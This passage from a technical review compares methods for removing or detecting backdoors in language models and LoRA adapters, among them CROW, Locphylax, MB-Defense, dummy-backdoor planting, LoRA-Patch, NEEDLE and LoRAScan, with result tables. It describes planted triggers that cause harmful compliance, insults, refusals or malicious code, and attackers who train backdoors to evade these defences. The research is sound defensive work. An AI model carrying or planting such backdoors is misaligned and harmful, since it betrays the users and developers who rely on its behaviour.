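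| Model and behaviour | CROW, Min and colleagues | CROW, Li and Kim's rerun | Li and Kim's repair, full model | Li and Kim's repair, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insult | 0.5 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, insult | 2.1 | 24.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-7B, insult | 1.8 | 40.3 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 4.7 | 51.4 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 7.0 | 68.4 | 26.5 | 12.9 |

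The largest gap is for the BadNets insult backdoor on Mistral, where CROW left an ASR of 1% in the original experiment and 97% in the rerun.

The rerun shows that CROW is sensitive to how it is trained, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, because it also replaced the adapter with full fine-tuning. Li and Kim say they ran the fairer test too, with an adapter at ordinary learning rates, and CROW left "relatively high" attack success rates. They also report that fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001 without CROW's consistency loss cut these rates significantly. They give no figures for either result, so it is impossible to say how much of CROW's success comes from a high learning rate.

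Min and colleagues' results suggest that large steps aren't the whole explanation. Applying the constraint only to the embeddings left the BadNets refusal backdoor at 98% on Llama-2-7B, compared with 20% for CROW. If both used the same learning rate, as the training description implies, the layer-by-layer constraint caused most of the reduction.

A high learning rate is acceptable if it removes the backdoor and leaves the model useful, and Luong and Chen's theory favours strong updates. For the BadNets insult backdoor on Llama-2-7B, Li and Kim also use MMLU to measure how much ability the model keeps. From their results, we calculate a rough TrojAI Fidelity of 0.90 for their full-model repair and 0.59 for their rerun of CROW. CROW's original experiments have no MMLU scores for comparison.

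### Stronger and better-informed attackers

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) tested CROW independently in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, using its published code and settings. Their attacker controls the whole training process and wants a model to speak well or badly of a topic such as abortion, OpenAI or Joe Biden. A language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. Clean Llama-2-7B scored 0.13, and the strongest backdoors raised this to about 0.5.

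CROW weakened many of these backdoors, but the strongest negative ones kept high scores. It also overcorrected some of the positive ones, leaving the model more negative than before the attack. MMLU scores fell substantially below the clean model's 0.46 across the attacks, which suggests that MT-Bench had understated how much the repair reduced the model's ability. Das and colleagues found that CleanGen, which compares the suspect model's output with a clean model's during generation, removed more of the bias with little loss of ability, but it requires running two models for every answer.

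That attacker was powerful but did not specifically try to evade CROW. Min and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the method could train a backdoor to disturb the layers less, but they did not test this. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for concern. On Llama-3.1-8B, CROW cut an ordinary backdoor's ASR from 95% to 7%, but the ASR of a backdoor designed to survive later repairs was 97% after CROW.

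Neither of the other two methods has been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Li and Kim criticise defences based on hidden-state consistency because attackers can disguise that signal, but their own method also relies on a predictable feature. An attacker could run the same search before releasing a model, then train the backdoor into channels that score low.

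## Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Li and Kim plant test backdoors in copies of a suspect model, but only to identify which channels to reset. A defender can also plant a known backdoor in the suspect model itself and then train it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. Four research groups reported between October 2025 and June 2026 that training away one backdoor can weaken others in the same model.

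Despite an apparent conflict, these results could be consistent with the premise of TeleLoRA, because the two concern different kinds of transfer and either kind could occur without the other. Lin and colleagues argue that a repair needs data about each model's own trigger, because one model's Trojan is absent from the next. Their claim concerns transfer across models, where a defender uses repair examples for one model's trigger on another model. The newer results show transfer across triggers within the same model, where training against one trigger weakens a different one.

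### Why planting might help

Earlier, training model Q on repair examples for P's trigger, "copper lantern", had little to correct because Q refuses only when "winter ledger" appears. Q's defender can instead train it to refuse "copper lantern" prompts first and then train it to answer them again, so that the second step has a definite error to correct.

Whether "winter ledger" also stops working depends on how Q gets from each phrase to a refusal. Suppose the two phrases add unrelated directions to the input of an early layer, but both produce the same vector m at a later layer, which turns m into a refusal. A rank-one adapter that cancels m there stops both phrases from working. Without planting, "copper lantern" would never produce m, so training on that phrase would not teach the adapter to cancel m. But if planting creates a separate route to the refusal, the repair may remove only that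 route. Q may also use m to refuse dangerous requests, in which case cancelling m would make the model less safe.

### Locphylax: making the triggers converge

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, introduce a method called Locphylax, which they presented at the ACL conference in 2026. (This is a different Lin from TeleLoRA's.) The defender has clean training data but knows neither the trigger nor the planted response. The method has two stages:

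1. Injection: fine-tune the suspect model on clean examples and on examples of two new triggers, such as "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", which both produce the answer "What can I say".
2. Recovery: fine-tune it on clean examples and on prompts that contain the new triggers, this time with correct answers.

During injection, an extra loss pulls the two new triggers together. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the model's average final-layer states for prompts with each trigger, and let V₁ and V₂ be the mean squared distances of the individual prompts from those averages. The terms of the loss then add up to

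L_cluster = 2(V₁ + V₂ + ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

The loss is smallest when every prompt with either of the new triggers ends in the same state. The defender has no examples of the attacker's trigger, so the loss has no term for it. Yet when Lin, Yu and colleagues plotted the final-layer states of a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B, prompts with the attacker's trigger lay close to those with the new ones. They call this backdoor aggregation and explain it as overwriting, in which the new response replaces the old one. In one example, the attacker's trigger made a Llama model begin its answer with "Aha". After injection, the same trigger produced "What can I say?", and after recovery it produced the correct answer.

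The clustering is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, because the final-layer state at the end of a prompt determines the first word of the answer. Triggers that produce the same answer should end up close together there even if they work through different mechanisms. In the middle layers, the triggers still followed different paths. A better test disabled the selectivity of individual attention heads. Before injection, the attacker's trigger depended most on heads in layer 18, but afterwards it depended on heads in layer 4, as the new triggers did.

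These are the results on film reviews, in per cent, averaged over three triggers (a word, a phrase and a paragraph):

| Model | ASR before | ASR, clean fine-tuning | ASR, Locphylax | Accuracy before | Accuracy, Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6 | 41.5 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 2.9 | 95.1 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | 89.6 | 4.4 | 94.3 | 94.4 |

The abstract's average ASR of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks" is the mean of these three results, so it covers film reviews only. Average MMLU scores rose by about half a point. Locphylax also cut ASR to between 0% and 8% for backdoors that attackers had planted through reinforcement learning or by editing the weights directly. The worst result was for a sentence-structure trigger on harmful requests, which still worked 23% of the time. That trigger was also the least like the defender's own, which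 were inserted phrases.

The results are more impressive because the known and unknown backdoors triggered different responses. Lin, Yu and colleagues describe the attacker's fine-tuning as full-parameter training and don't mention using a LoRA adapter for the repair.

### MB-Defense: merging and breaking

In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) assume a defender with more control, who trains the model on instruction data that an attacker has already poisoned. Someone who downloads a finished model can't use their method, MB-Defense, in this form.

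In the merging stage, the defender replaces 4% of the training data with examples of four triggers, "mn", "bb", "pt" and "mt", each paired with a nonsense response such as "Bitter climb window scatter hum softly iron". The model learns these backdoors alongside the attacker's and partly mixes them up. Kim and Lee found that the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's refusals and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced nonsense.

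The breaking stage uses 128 clean examples. If x is a prompt, y its correct answer, x_d the prompt with a defensive trigger and y_d the nonsense response, the loss is

L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ( π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d) )

CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, π is the model's probability for an answer, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and λ = 0.1. The second term should make the correct answer more probable than the nonsense, but as printed it has little effect when the backdoor is strong. If the nonsense is 99 times as probable as the correct answer, the slope of log σ with respect to the log of the ratio is only 0.005. The slope would be 0.99 if σ were applied to the log of the ratio instead of the ratio itself. Given how well the method works, the missing logarithm is probably a misprint.

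The attacker used four kinds of trigger: a rare word, an added sentence, a sentence structure, and the style of prompts rewritten by GPT-4o. The defender had prepared for none of them. These are averages over the four, in per cent, where the last three columns show how often the model answered ordinary prompts correctly:

| Model and planted behaviour | ASR, no defence | ASR, MB-Defense | Correct, no defence | Correct, MB-Defense | Correct, trained on clean data |
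|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, insults | 89.9 | 0.4 | 51.2 | 53.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama2-7B, refusals | 87.1 | 2.4 | 39.7 | 52.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, insults | 69.7 | 0.1 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, refusals | 63.1 | 0.8 | 73.5 | 81.2 | 90.4 |

Fine-tuning all the weights on the same 128 clean examples, without the defensive triggers, left the average ASR at 60%. MB-Defense did far better, but Qwen still answered about a tenth fewer prompts correctly than a model trained on clean data. Kim and Lee don't mention LoRA, and their learning rate of 0.000005 is typical of full fine-tuning.

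The method can also backfire. On Qwen3-1.7B, the rare-word insult backdoor had an ASR of 7% with no defence and 0% with four defensive triggers, but 79% with six. Kim and Lee suggest that too many different triggers teach the model that any odd pattern calls for a special response. The share of correct answers also fell from 77% to 65%, which would give the defender some warning. In Li and Kim's experiments, by contrast, increasing the number of test backdoors from one to six lowered the ASR of a refusal backdoor from 41% to 11%, perhaps because they plant each test backdoor in a separate copy of the model, where the backdoors can't merge into a single rule.

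Kim and Lee's control supports the idea of a broad rule for odd strings. After the merging stage, they measured the share of a string's change to the model's final state that lies in the attacker's main directions. For the rare-word insult backdoor, this share was 0.43 for the defensive triggers and 0.47 for "zxfv", a string the model had never seen as a trigger. When the attacker's trigger was a sentence structure or a rewriting style, however, the defensive triggers resembled it more than harmless changes did.

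*P2P* (2025) also plants harmless triggers, but keeps using them in prompts after training to restrict the model to a set of alternative labels. This is meant to stop the attacker's backdoor from activating, not to remove it from the weights.

### Unlearning one of eight backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested transfer across triggers more directly, without any loss designed to merge them. They put eight backdoors into each model, removed one at a time and measured what happened to the other seven. The planted behaviours formed four pairs:

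- switching to French or German
- describing something positive or negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in upper or lower case

They used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, a French-English model family. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, they planted all eight backdoors through 50 steps of continued pretraining. Gaperon's developers had already planted the two language backdoors during its original pretraining, so Bouger and colleagues added only the other six.

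Each removal took 20 training steps, each on 1,024 texts. About 205 of the 20,480 texts (1%) contained the trigger followed by its ordinary continuation. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors working, so simple forgetting can't explain the results.

On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, while removing the "Bob" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. On Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened both language backdoors, although Gaperon had learned them much earlier. This order is the closest to a real repair, where the defender would plant a backdoor after the attacker had.

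The two fixed sentences resisted transfer in every model. On Llama-3.1-8B, their average ASR stayed near 100% after backdoors from other pairs were removed. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did affect some of the others, so transfer can work in only one direction. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than the other behaviours.

To explain the pattern, they introduce the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). They first measure how far a removal moves the activations of each attention head and feed-forward block on text with a given trigger. They do this for the removal under study and for the removal that targeted that trigger directly. CASD is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of distances. A low CASD went with a low ASR, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B. ASR usually stayed high until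 CASD fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

However, CASD compares only how far activations moved, not in which direction. If one removal turns an activation of (1, 0) into (0, 1) and another turns it into (0, −1), both have moved it by the same cosine distance, so their CASD is zero. A defender also can't calculate CASD for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the backdoor's trigger.

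Each trigger consisted of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore phrases of that form. In one test, they replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. They attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoor pair.

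Removing the backdoors barely changed general ability, but a defender would also have to account for the loss from planting them. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 70.0 when the researchers planted the backdoors, and didn't recover afterwards. They attribute the drop to continued pretraining on web text, and don't mention using a low-rank adapter for that training.

### A dummy backdoor planted with LoRA

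The best evidence for adapters comes from *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), which uses LoRA both to plant and to remove the known, or dummy, backdoor. The defender must know what kind of behaviour the attacker planted, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

In the main experiments, the attacker's trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model to comply when the word "BadMagic" appears, using 200 examples, while other examples teach it to keep refusing without the trigger. Then 200 repair examples teach it to refuse harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". The table shows the share of 99 harmful prompts that the model did not refuse, in per cent:

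| Model and unknown trigger | Unknown trigger, before | "BadMagic", before planting | No trigger, before | Unknown trigger, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random string | 83.8 | 33.3 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentence structure | 77.8 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, random string | 84.8 | 34.3 | 14.1 | 1.0 |
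| Qwen2.5-7B, Shakespearean style | 87.9 | 8.1 | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sentence structure | 74.7 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B, random string | 77.8 | 12.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Shakespearean style | 86.9 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B, sentence structure | 54.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

On MT-Bench, Llama and Qwen mostly kept or slightly improved their scores, while Mistral lost about half a point out of 10. Full fine-tuning of a smaller Qwen model also worked, leaving an ASR of 2% to 6%. CROW left an ASR of 76% to 91% on Llama, which adds to doubts about how well it works outside its original experiments.

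The third column shows that "BadMagic" set off the random-string backdoor on a third of prompts in Llama and Qwen before either model had been trained on the word. Like Lelle's RFC classifier, both models had learned a broader trigger than the attacker intended. The word had much less effect on the style and structure backdoors, but planting and then removing the "BadMagic" backdoor also repaired the models that had them.

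Iwahana and colleagues explain this by comparing the average change in activations that each trigger causes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. As with Locphylax, some of this similarity may only reflect similar answers, which they acknowledge.

Their comparison also lacks a control that trains the model to refuse "BadMagic" prompts without planting the backdoor first. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, without any trigger, left an ASR of 24% to 88% on Llama, so training on refusals alone isn't enough. The missing control would show how much of the improvement comes from planting the backdoor and how much from training the model to refuse requests that contain an odd word.

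### Must the known backdoor resemble the unknown one?

| Study | Training | Known and unknown triggers | Known and unknown responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Yu and colleagues | No adapter mentioned | Mostly inserted text in both | Different |
| Kim and Lee | No adapter mentioned | Rare words against four types | Different |
| Bouger and colleagues | No adapter mentioned | Same form | Different, some closely related |
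| Iwahana and colleagues | LoRA, with one test of full fine-tuning | A rare word against three types | Same kind |

Matching the unknown backdoor's type of trigger seems to matter less than matching its response, though results conflict on whether the responses need to match. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that insulted the user, removing it did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. Li and Kim had a similar problem when their test backdoors produced insults and the hidden one produced refusals. But Locphylax and MB-Defense suppressed backdoors whose responses were nothing like those of the planted ones.

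One possible reason is that these two methods try to make the unknown trigger produce the defender's response, so the responses no longer differ when the repair begins. The choice of prompts may matter too. An insult backdoor acts on harmless questions, so training it away does not train the model to refuse harmful ones.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a failure in backdoored image classifiers. The researchers searched each classifier for alternative triggers, then fine-tuned it on correctly labeled images containing them. For three of the attacks on one dataset, the ASR of these same triggers stayed above 95%. Because the fine-tuning didn't neutralize even the triggers it used, we can infer little from these results about whether neutralizing one trigger would neutralize others.

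Neither Bouger et al. nor Iwahana et al. tested against an attacker who knows about the defence. Both point out that such an attacker could design a backdoor that changes the model's activations in an unusual way.

### From one model to another

None of these four studies tests whether repair examples for one model's trigger can repair a different model, so they don't refute Lin and colleagues' premise. In every successful repair, the target model had already learned to misbehave on the known trigger, and the repair examples corrected that misbehaviour. The defender still needed examples that matched the target model, but could get them by planting a trigger instead of finding the attacker's.

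A pool of repair examples doesn't do this by itself, which is probably one reason Lin and colleagues' LoRA baseline achieved so little. The "BadMagic" figures suggest that a pool could still help a little if the hidden trigger is also an odd string, but they give less reason to expect help if the trigger is a style or a sentence structure.

The examples could still be reused across many models, provided the planted behaviour is of the right kind. Iwahana and colleagues used the same dummy trigger on Llama, Qwen and Mistral, so a defender could keep one set of planting and repair examples and train a new adapter on each suspect model.

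*Plato's Form* (2026) comes closer to transfer across models. Its method, ProtoPurify, compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to build a prototype of the changes that backdoors make, then suppresses the matching parts of a suspect model. It left clean models largely intact, as their changes barely matched the prototype. But ProtoPurify pools changes to models rather than repair examples, so the paper doesn't show whether pooling repair examples would also work.

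A researcher could test this directly on the released TrojAI models by training one adapter on a pool of repair examples from other models, and a second on the same examples after planting the pool's triggers in the target. If only the second adapter lowered the hidden trigger's ASR, the first would have failed because the target did not react to the pool's triggers. If neither did, the hidden backdoor probably works too differently from those in the pool, and the defender would need examples of the hidden trigger or at least of the behaviour it causes.

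## Repairing a backdoored adapter on a trusted base model

In the repairs described so far, the defender tries to fix a suspect model. The backdoor can instead be in a LoRA adapter that a user downloads from a stranger and adds to a base model from a developer they trust. Deleting the adapter leaves a clean base model, but the user also loses the skill they downloaded the adapter for. The hard part is removing the backdoor while keeping that skill.

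### What a clean base model makes possible

The defender can now compare the suspect model with a clean one, which TeleLoRA's generator could not do. The attacker controls only the update BA, so a backdoor in a rank-8 adapter can change each matrix's output in at most eight directions, however complex the trigger. Fu and Gao (2026) set B to zero in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0% in all their poisoned models.

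The adapter's legitimate skill has to fit into the same eight directions as the backdoor. In a poisoned Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, Fu and Gao compared the main direction in which a trigger changes the adapter's output with the main direction of its output on clean text. The squared cosine between them averaged 0.55 across the matrices, compared with an expected 0.125 for two unrelated directions in eight dimensions. A repair that deletes the trigger's direction will often delete part of the skill too.

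### Mixing the suspect weights with clean ones

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of backdoored adapters. The researchers collected 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier to tell them apart by their weights, usually with close to 100% accuracy. A classifier trained on one kind of attack often did no better than chance on another, but training on three kinds raised its accuracy on a fourth to at least 90%.

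They also tried three repairs on a backdoored adapter for classifying IMDB film reviews. These are the results in per cent:

| Repair | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 96.9 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 9.8 | 93.9 |
| DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Fine-mixing | 7.2 | 96.1 |

Fine-mixing combines the backdoored weights with the original model's weights, then fine-tunes the result on clean data. It performed best of the three methods, with an attack success rate (ASR) close to the 4.6% that Sun and colleagues report without an attack.

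If the mixture is a weighted average, with a share m for the suspect model, the base weights drop out:

m(W + BA) + (1 − m)W = W + mBA

Mixing the backdoored model's weights with those of its trusted base only scales down the adapter. This weakens both the backdoor and the adapter's task skill, so fine-tuning on clean data has to restore the skill. The method worked for one adapter on a two-label task, with clean data available.

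Later work has made detection simpler. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reached 100% accuracy on three model families using logistic regression on 20 statistics per adapter. Lelle found that the size of BA alone separated the backdoored adapters in that study from the clean ones. These methods can identify adapters to discard, but they don't repair them.

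### How LoRA-Patch steers the last layers

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, try to keep the adapter in use without knowing the trigger. They rely on earlier work showing that a language model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its activations. To find it, they run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and compute, at each layer l,

r_l = mean of h_l on harmful prompts − mean of h_l on harmless prompts

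where h_l is the hidden state. They do this for the base model and again with the adapter attached. Scaling the two results to length 1 gives b for the base and c for the suspect model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a clean adapter turned the refusal direction moderately away from the base model's, and five backdoored adapters turned it much further.

The patch then adds a fixed vector to the hidden state in each of the last eight layers:

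o = c − (c·b)b

h_l′ = h_l + 1.1b + 0.6 o/‖o‖

Suppose b = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8). Then o = (0, 0.8), and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6) to every hidden state. This pushes each state by 1.1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.14 along c, the suspect model's own refusal direction. Without the second term, the push would be only 0.66.

The patch adds the same vector whether or not the trigger is present, so it makes the model more likely to refuse in general and doesn't cancel the trigger itself. The formula scales both parts to a fixed length, so the vector's size doesn't depend on how far the adapter has turned the refusal direction, and a clean adapter gets as large a correction as a badly backdoored one.

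LoRA-Patch stores steering vectors and leaves all the weights unchanged, so despite its name, it does not produce a LoRA adapter. The procedure and the probe prompts are generic, but the defender computes a new patch for each adapter. In the terms used earlier, LoRA-Patch is a trigger-free procedure.

### LoRA-Patch against fine-tuning, pruning and CROW

Huo and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and poisoned 5% of the data. The five attacks were BadNets, VPI, Sleeper, CTBA and MTBA, with the same kinds of trigger as in CROW's tests. Each cell gives ASR followed by accuracy on GSM8K, in per cent, averaged over the five attacks:

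| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 72.3 | 73.7 / 70.6 | 78.2 / 59.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 78.4 / 69.4 | 72.7 / 69.5 | 78.6 / 58.9 |
| Pruning | 80.2 / 71.9 | 75.0 / 68.7 | 75.8 / 59.1 |
| CROW | 74.6 / 69.6 | 71.7 / 70.4 | 78.6 / 56.7 |
| LoRA-Patch | 39.0 / 70.3 | 40.2 / 69.2 | 50.1 / 57.4 |

LoRA-Patch was the only one of the four methods that weakened the backdoors much, but they still worked on 22% to 58% of triggered prompts, depending on the model and attack, so an attacker who can retry would soon succeed. With adapters for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 74% to 42% on Llama-3-8B but only from 79% to 71% on Mistral.

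Building the patch took 15 seconds on Llama-3-8B, excluding model loading time, and under 20 seconds in every case. CROW took 83 seconds. On clean adapters, the patch lowered GSM8K accuracy by at most 1.7 percentage points.

The default settings may not be the best. Huo and colleagues took their harmless prompts from GSM8K, the adapter's task. When they used general instructions instead, the average ASR on Llama-3-8B fell to 23% and accuracy rose slightly, so a defender doesn't need to know what the adapter is for. The choice of layers matters more, since steering the middle layers or all layers reduced accuracy to zero.

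Another test involved an attacker who knows the defence and trains the adapter to keep the base model's refusal directions. In this test, the patch cut the average attack success rate from 79% to 35% for ordinary adapters, but only from 79% to 62% for those trained to evade it.

Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help if the base model is backdoored or if the user has no access to its activations. They have not tested larger models, and results may also vary with the probe prompts.

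### Backdoors that have nothing to do with refusal

All five attacks made the model comply with harmful requests, which a push towards refusal directly counters. If a backdoor instead makes the model refuse harmless requests, the same push would help the attacker. If it inserts an advertisement or a line of malicious code, the user's request may be harmless, leaving the model nothing to refuse. Huo and colleagues tested no backdoors of these kinds, and they report no test of whether the patched model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

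The refusal directions may still hold some information about other backdoors. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that the direction separating triggered from ordinary responses overlaps with refusal directions even when the planted behaviour is an insult. Removing the whole backdoor direction from Gemma-3-4B cut the ASR to 5.5%, but harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. Their method, NEEDLE, needs to know the trigger. If d is the backdoor direction and the columns of R are four refusal directions, it computes

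u = d − RRᵀd

W′ = W − u(dᵀW)/‖u‖²

After this edit, the layer's output has no component along d, and its output along the refusal directions is unchanged. With NEEDLE, the ASR was 0% for backdoors that inserted a secret key into code, at most 3% for those that produced insults, and up to 15.5% for those that caused refusals, where the direction to remove nearly coincides with the directions to keep.

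Kim and colleagues also tried repair by fine-tuning on everyday instructions that contained the known trigger, paired with clean answers. This cut the insult and refusal backdoors to 1% or less but left the code backdoors at 84% to 92%. The code backdoors act only on coding requests, so on most everyday instructions the trigger caused no misbehaviour for training to correct. A model-specific repair can therefore fail even when the defender knows the trigger, if the training prompts are not the kind that activate the backdoor.

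### LoRAScan and the case against merging first

In *LoRAScan*, Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026) object to two common kinds of defence. One merges the adapter into the base model before looking for the backdoor, which they say dilutes the signal. The other, like the Obliviate method, trains a defensive adapter to repair a backdoored base model, but here the user trusts the base model.

LoRAScan leaves the adapter as it is and turns away triggered prompts:

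1. The defender runs 40 ordinary prompts through the model and records the size of Ax for every token, at every matrix that the adapter changes.
2. For each prompt and matrix, LoRAScan computes a spike score s = M log(1 + M/ā), where M is the largest of these sizes and ā is their average.
3. It keeps the 5% of matrices whose scores vary least on the ordinary prompts, standardises their scores and averages them.
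4. It rejects any new prompt whose average lies too far above the median for ordinary prompts.

The score s is higher when size is concentrated in a few tokens. If ten tokens all have size 1, s is 0.69. If all ten rise to 4, s is 2.77, but if only one rises to 4 and the rest stay at 1, s is 5.62.

Obidov and colleagues tested 75 adapters on five models, with the same five attack types and three planted behaviours: harmful compliance, insults and refusals. LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and let through 96.6% of clean ones. If clean scores followed a normal distribution, the threshold would have rejected about 0.1% of clean prompts, but it rejected 3.4%. If one prompt in a thousand were triggered, LoRAScan would reject about 34 clean prompts for each triggered prompt it rejected.

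Without a defence, the backdoors worked on 97% of triggered prompts. Obliviate made almost no difference, which supports the objection to defensive adapters. The objection to merging is weaker, because merging doesn't change the model's outputs. It only hides the intermediate value Ax, and a user who has the base model can subtract W from the merged weights to recover BA. The rival detectors differ from LoRAScan in other ways too. ONION, for instance, uses only the text of the prompt, so merging can't affect it.

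Clean fine-tuning was the second-best defence here, leaving an average ASR of 9%, although it did almost nothing in Huo and colleagues' tests. The planted behaviour explains part of the difference. After fine-tuning, ASR was about 1% for insult backdoors, 7% for refusal backdoors and 29% for harmful-compliance backdoors, the only kind that Huo and colleagues tested. Even the 29% makes the defence look more effective than it was. The trigger stopped mattering partly because some models now complied without it, and compliance with harmful requests that had no trigger rose from 9% to 28%.

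LoRAScan has to stay on because the backdoor is still in the adapter. It would also block innocent questions that contain the trigger. Obidov and colleagues give the example of someone asking what day Thanksgiving is when "Thanksgiving" is the trigger. They note that an attacker could train an adapter to produce smaller spikes, but they don't test one.

A defender could use the rejected prompts to repair the adapter itself. DUP had no clean answers for the texts it flagged, but here the trusted base model can supply them, at least for questions that don't need the adapter's skill. The defender could then train the adapter on the prompts and clean answers. Obidov and colleagues don't try this.

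### Cutting directions out of the adapter

Fu and Gao edit the adapter's weights. They add harmless phrases such as ", thank you" to a dozen instructions, record how the adapter's output changes at each matrix, and find the main direction u of that change. They then remove it:

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

This cut the ASR from 60% to 0% on the small Qwen model, whose backdoor produced a malicious shell command, and the edit took about a second. Adding "thank you" can reveal where a trigger acts because B stretches its inputs most along one direction, so almost any added phrase produces a change mostly along that direction. The method should fail when B has no dominant direction, and Fu and Gao think this is why their edit barely changed the ASR on Spark-X2.6-4B, one of the other models.

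The edit therefore removes roughly the adapter's strongest effect, whatever that effect is for. The model's perplexity on ordinary answers was 23.3 after the repair and 24.6 with the adapter switched off, so by this measure the user would have lost little by deleting the adapter. A different adapter, trained to keep answers in a set format, still did so 86% of the time after repair. An extended version of the method lowered perplexity to 6.5 by filling in the removed directions from a clean reference adapter, but a user who has a clean adapter for the same task has little need for the suspect one.

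*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes a more selective edit for models that take both images and text. The defender briefly trains a clean update from the same starting weights, then removes only the directions of the suspect update that lie at a large angle to the clean one. This should preserve more of the skill if the short training run finds the directions the skill uses.

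Fu and Gao also found that their basic edit leaves traces of the backdoor. After one pass of training on five poisoned examples, the repaired model's ASR was back at 100%, while the base model's was still 0%. After a second pass, the base model had fully learned the backdoor too. The traces therefore let an attacker restore the backdoor in one pass instead of two, which matters only if the attacker can still influence the user's next training data. Fu and Gao report the same rebound for a method they call LoRA-Patch, but their version edits B, so the result doesn't apply to Huo and colleagues' steering vectors.
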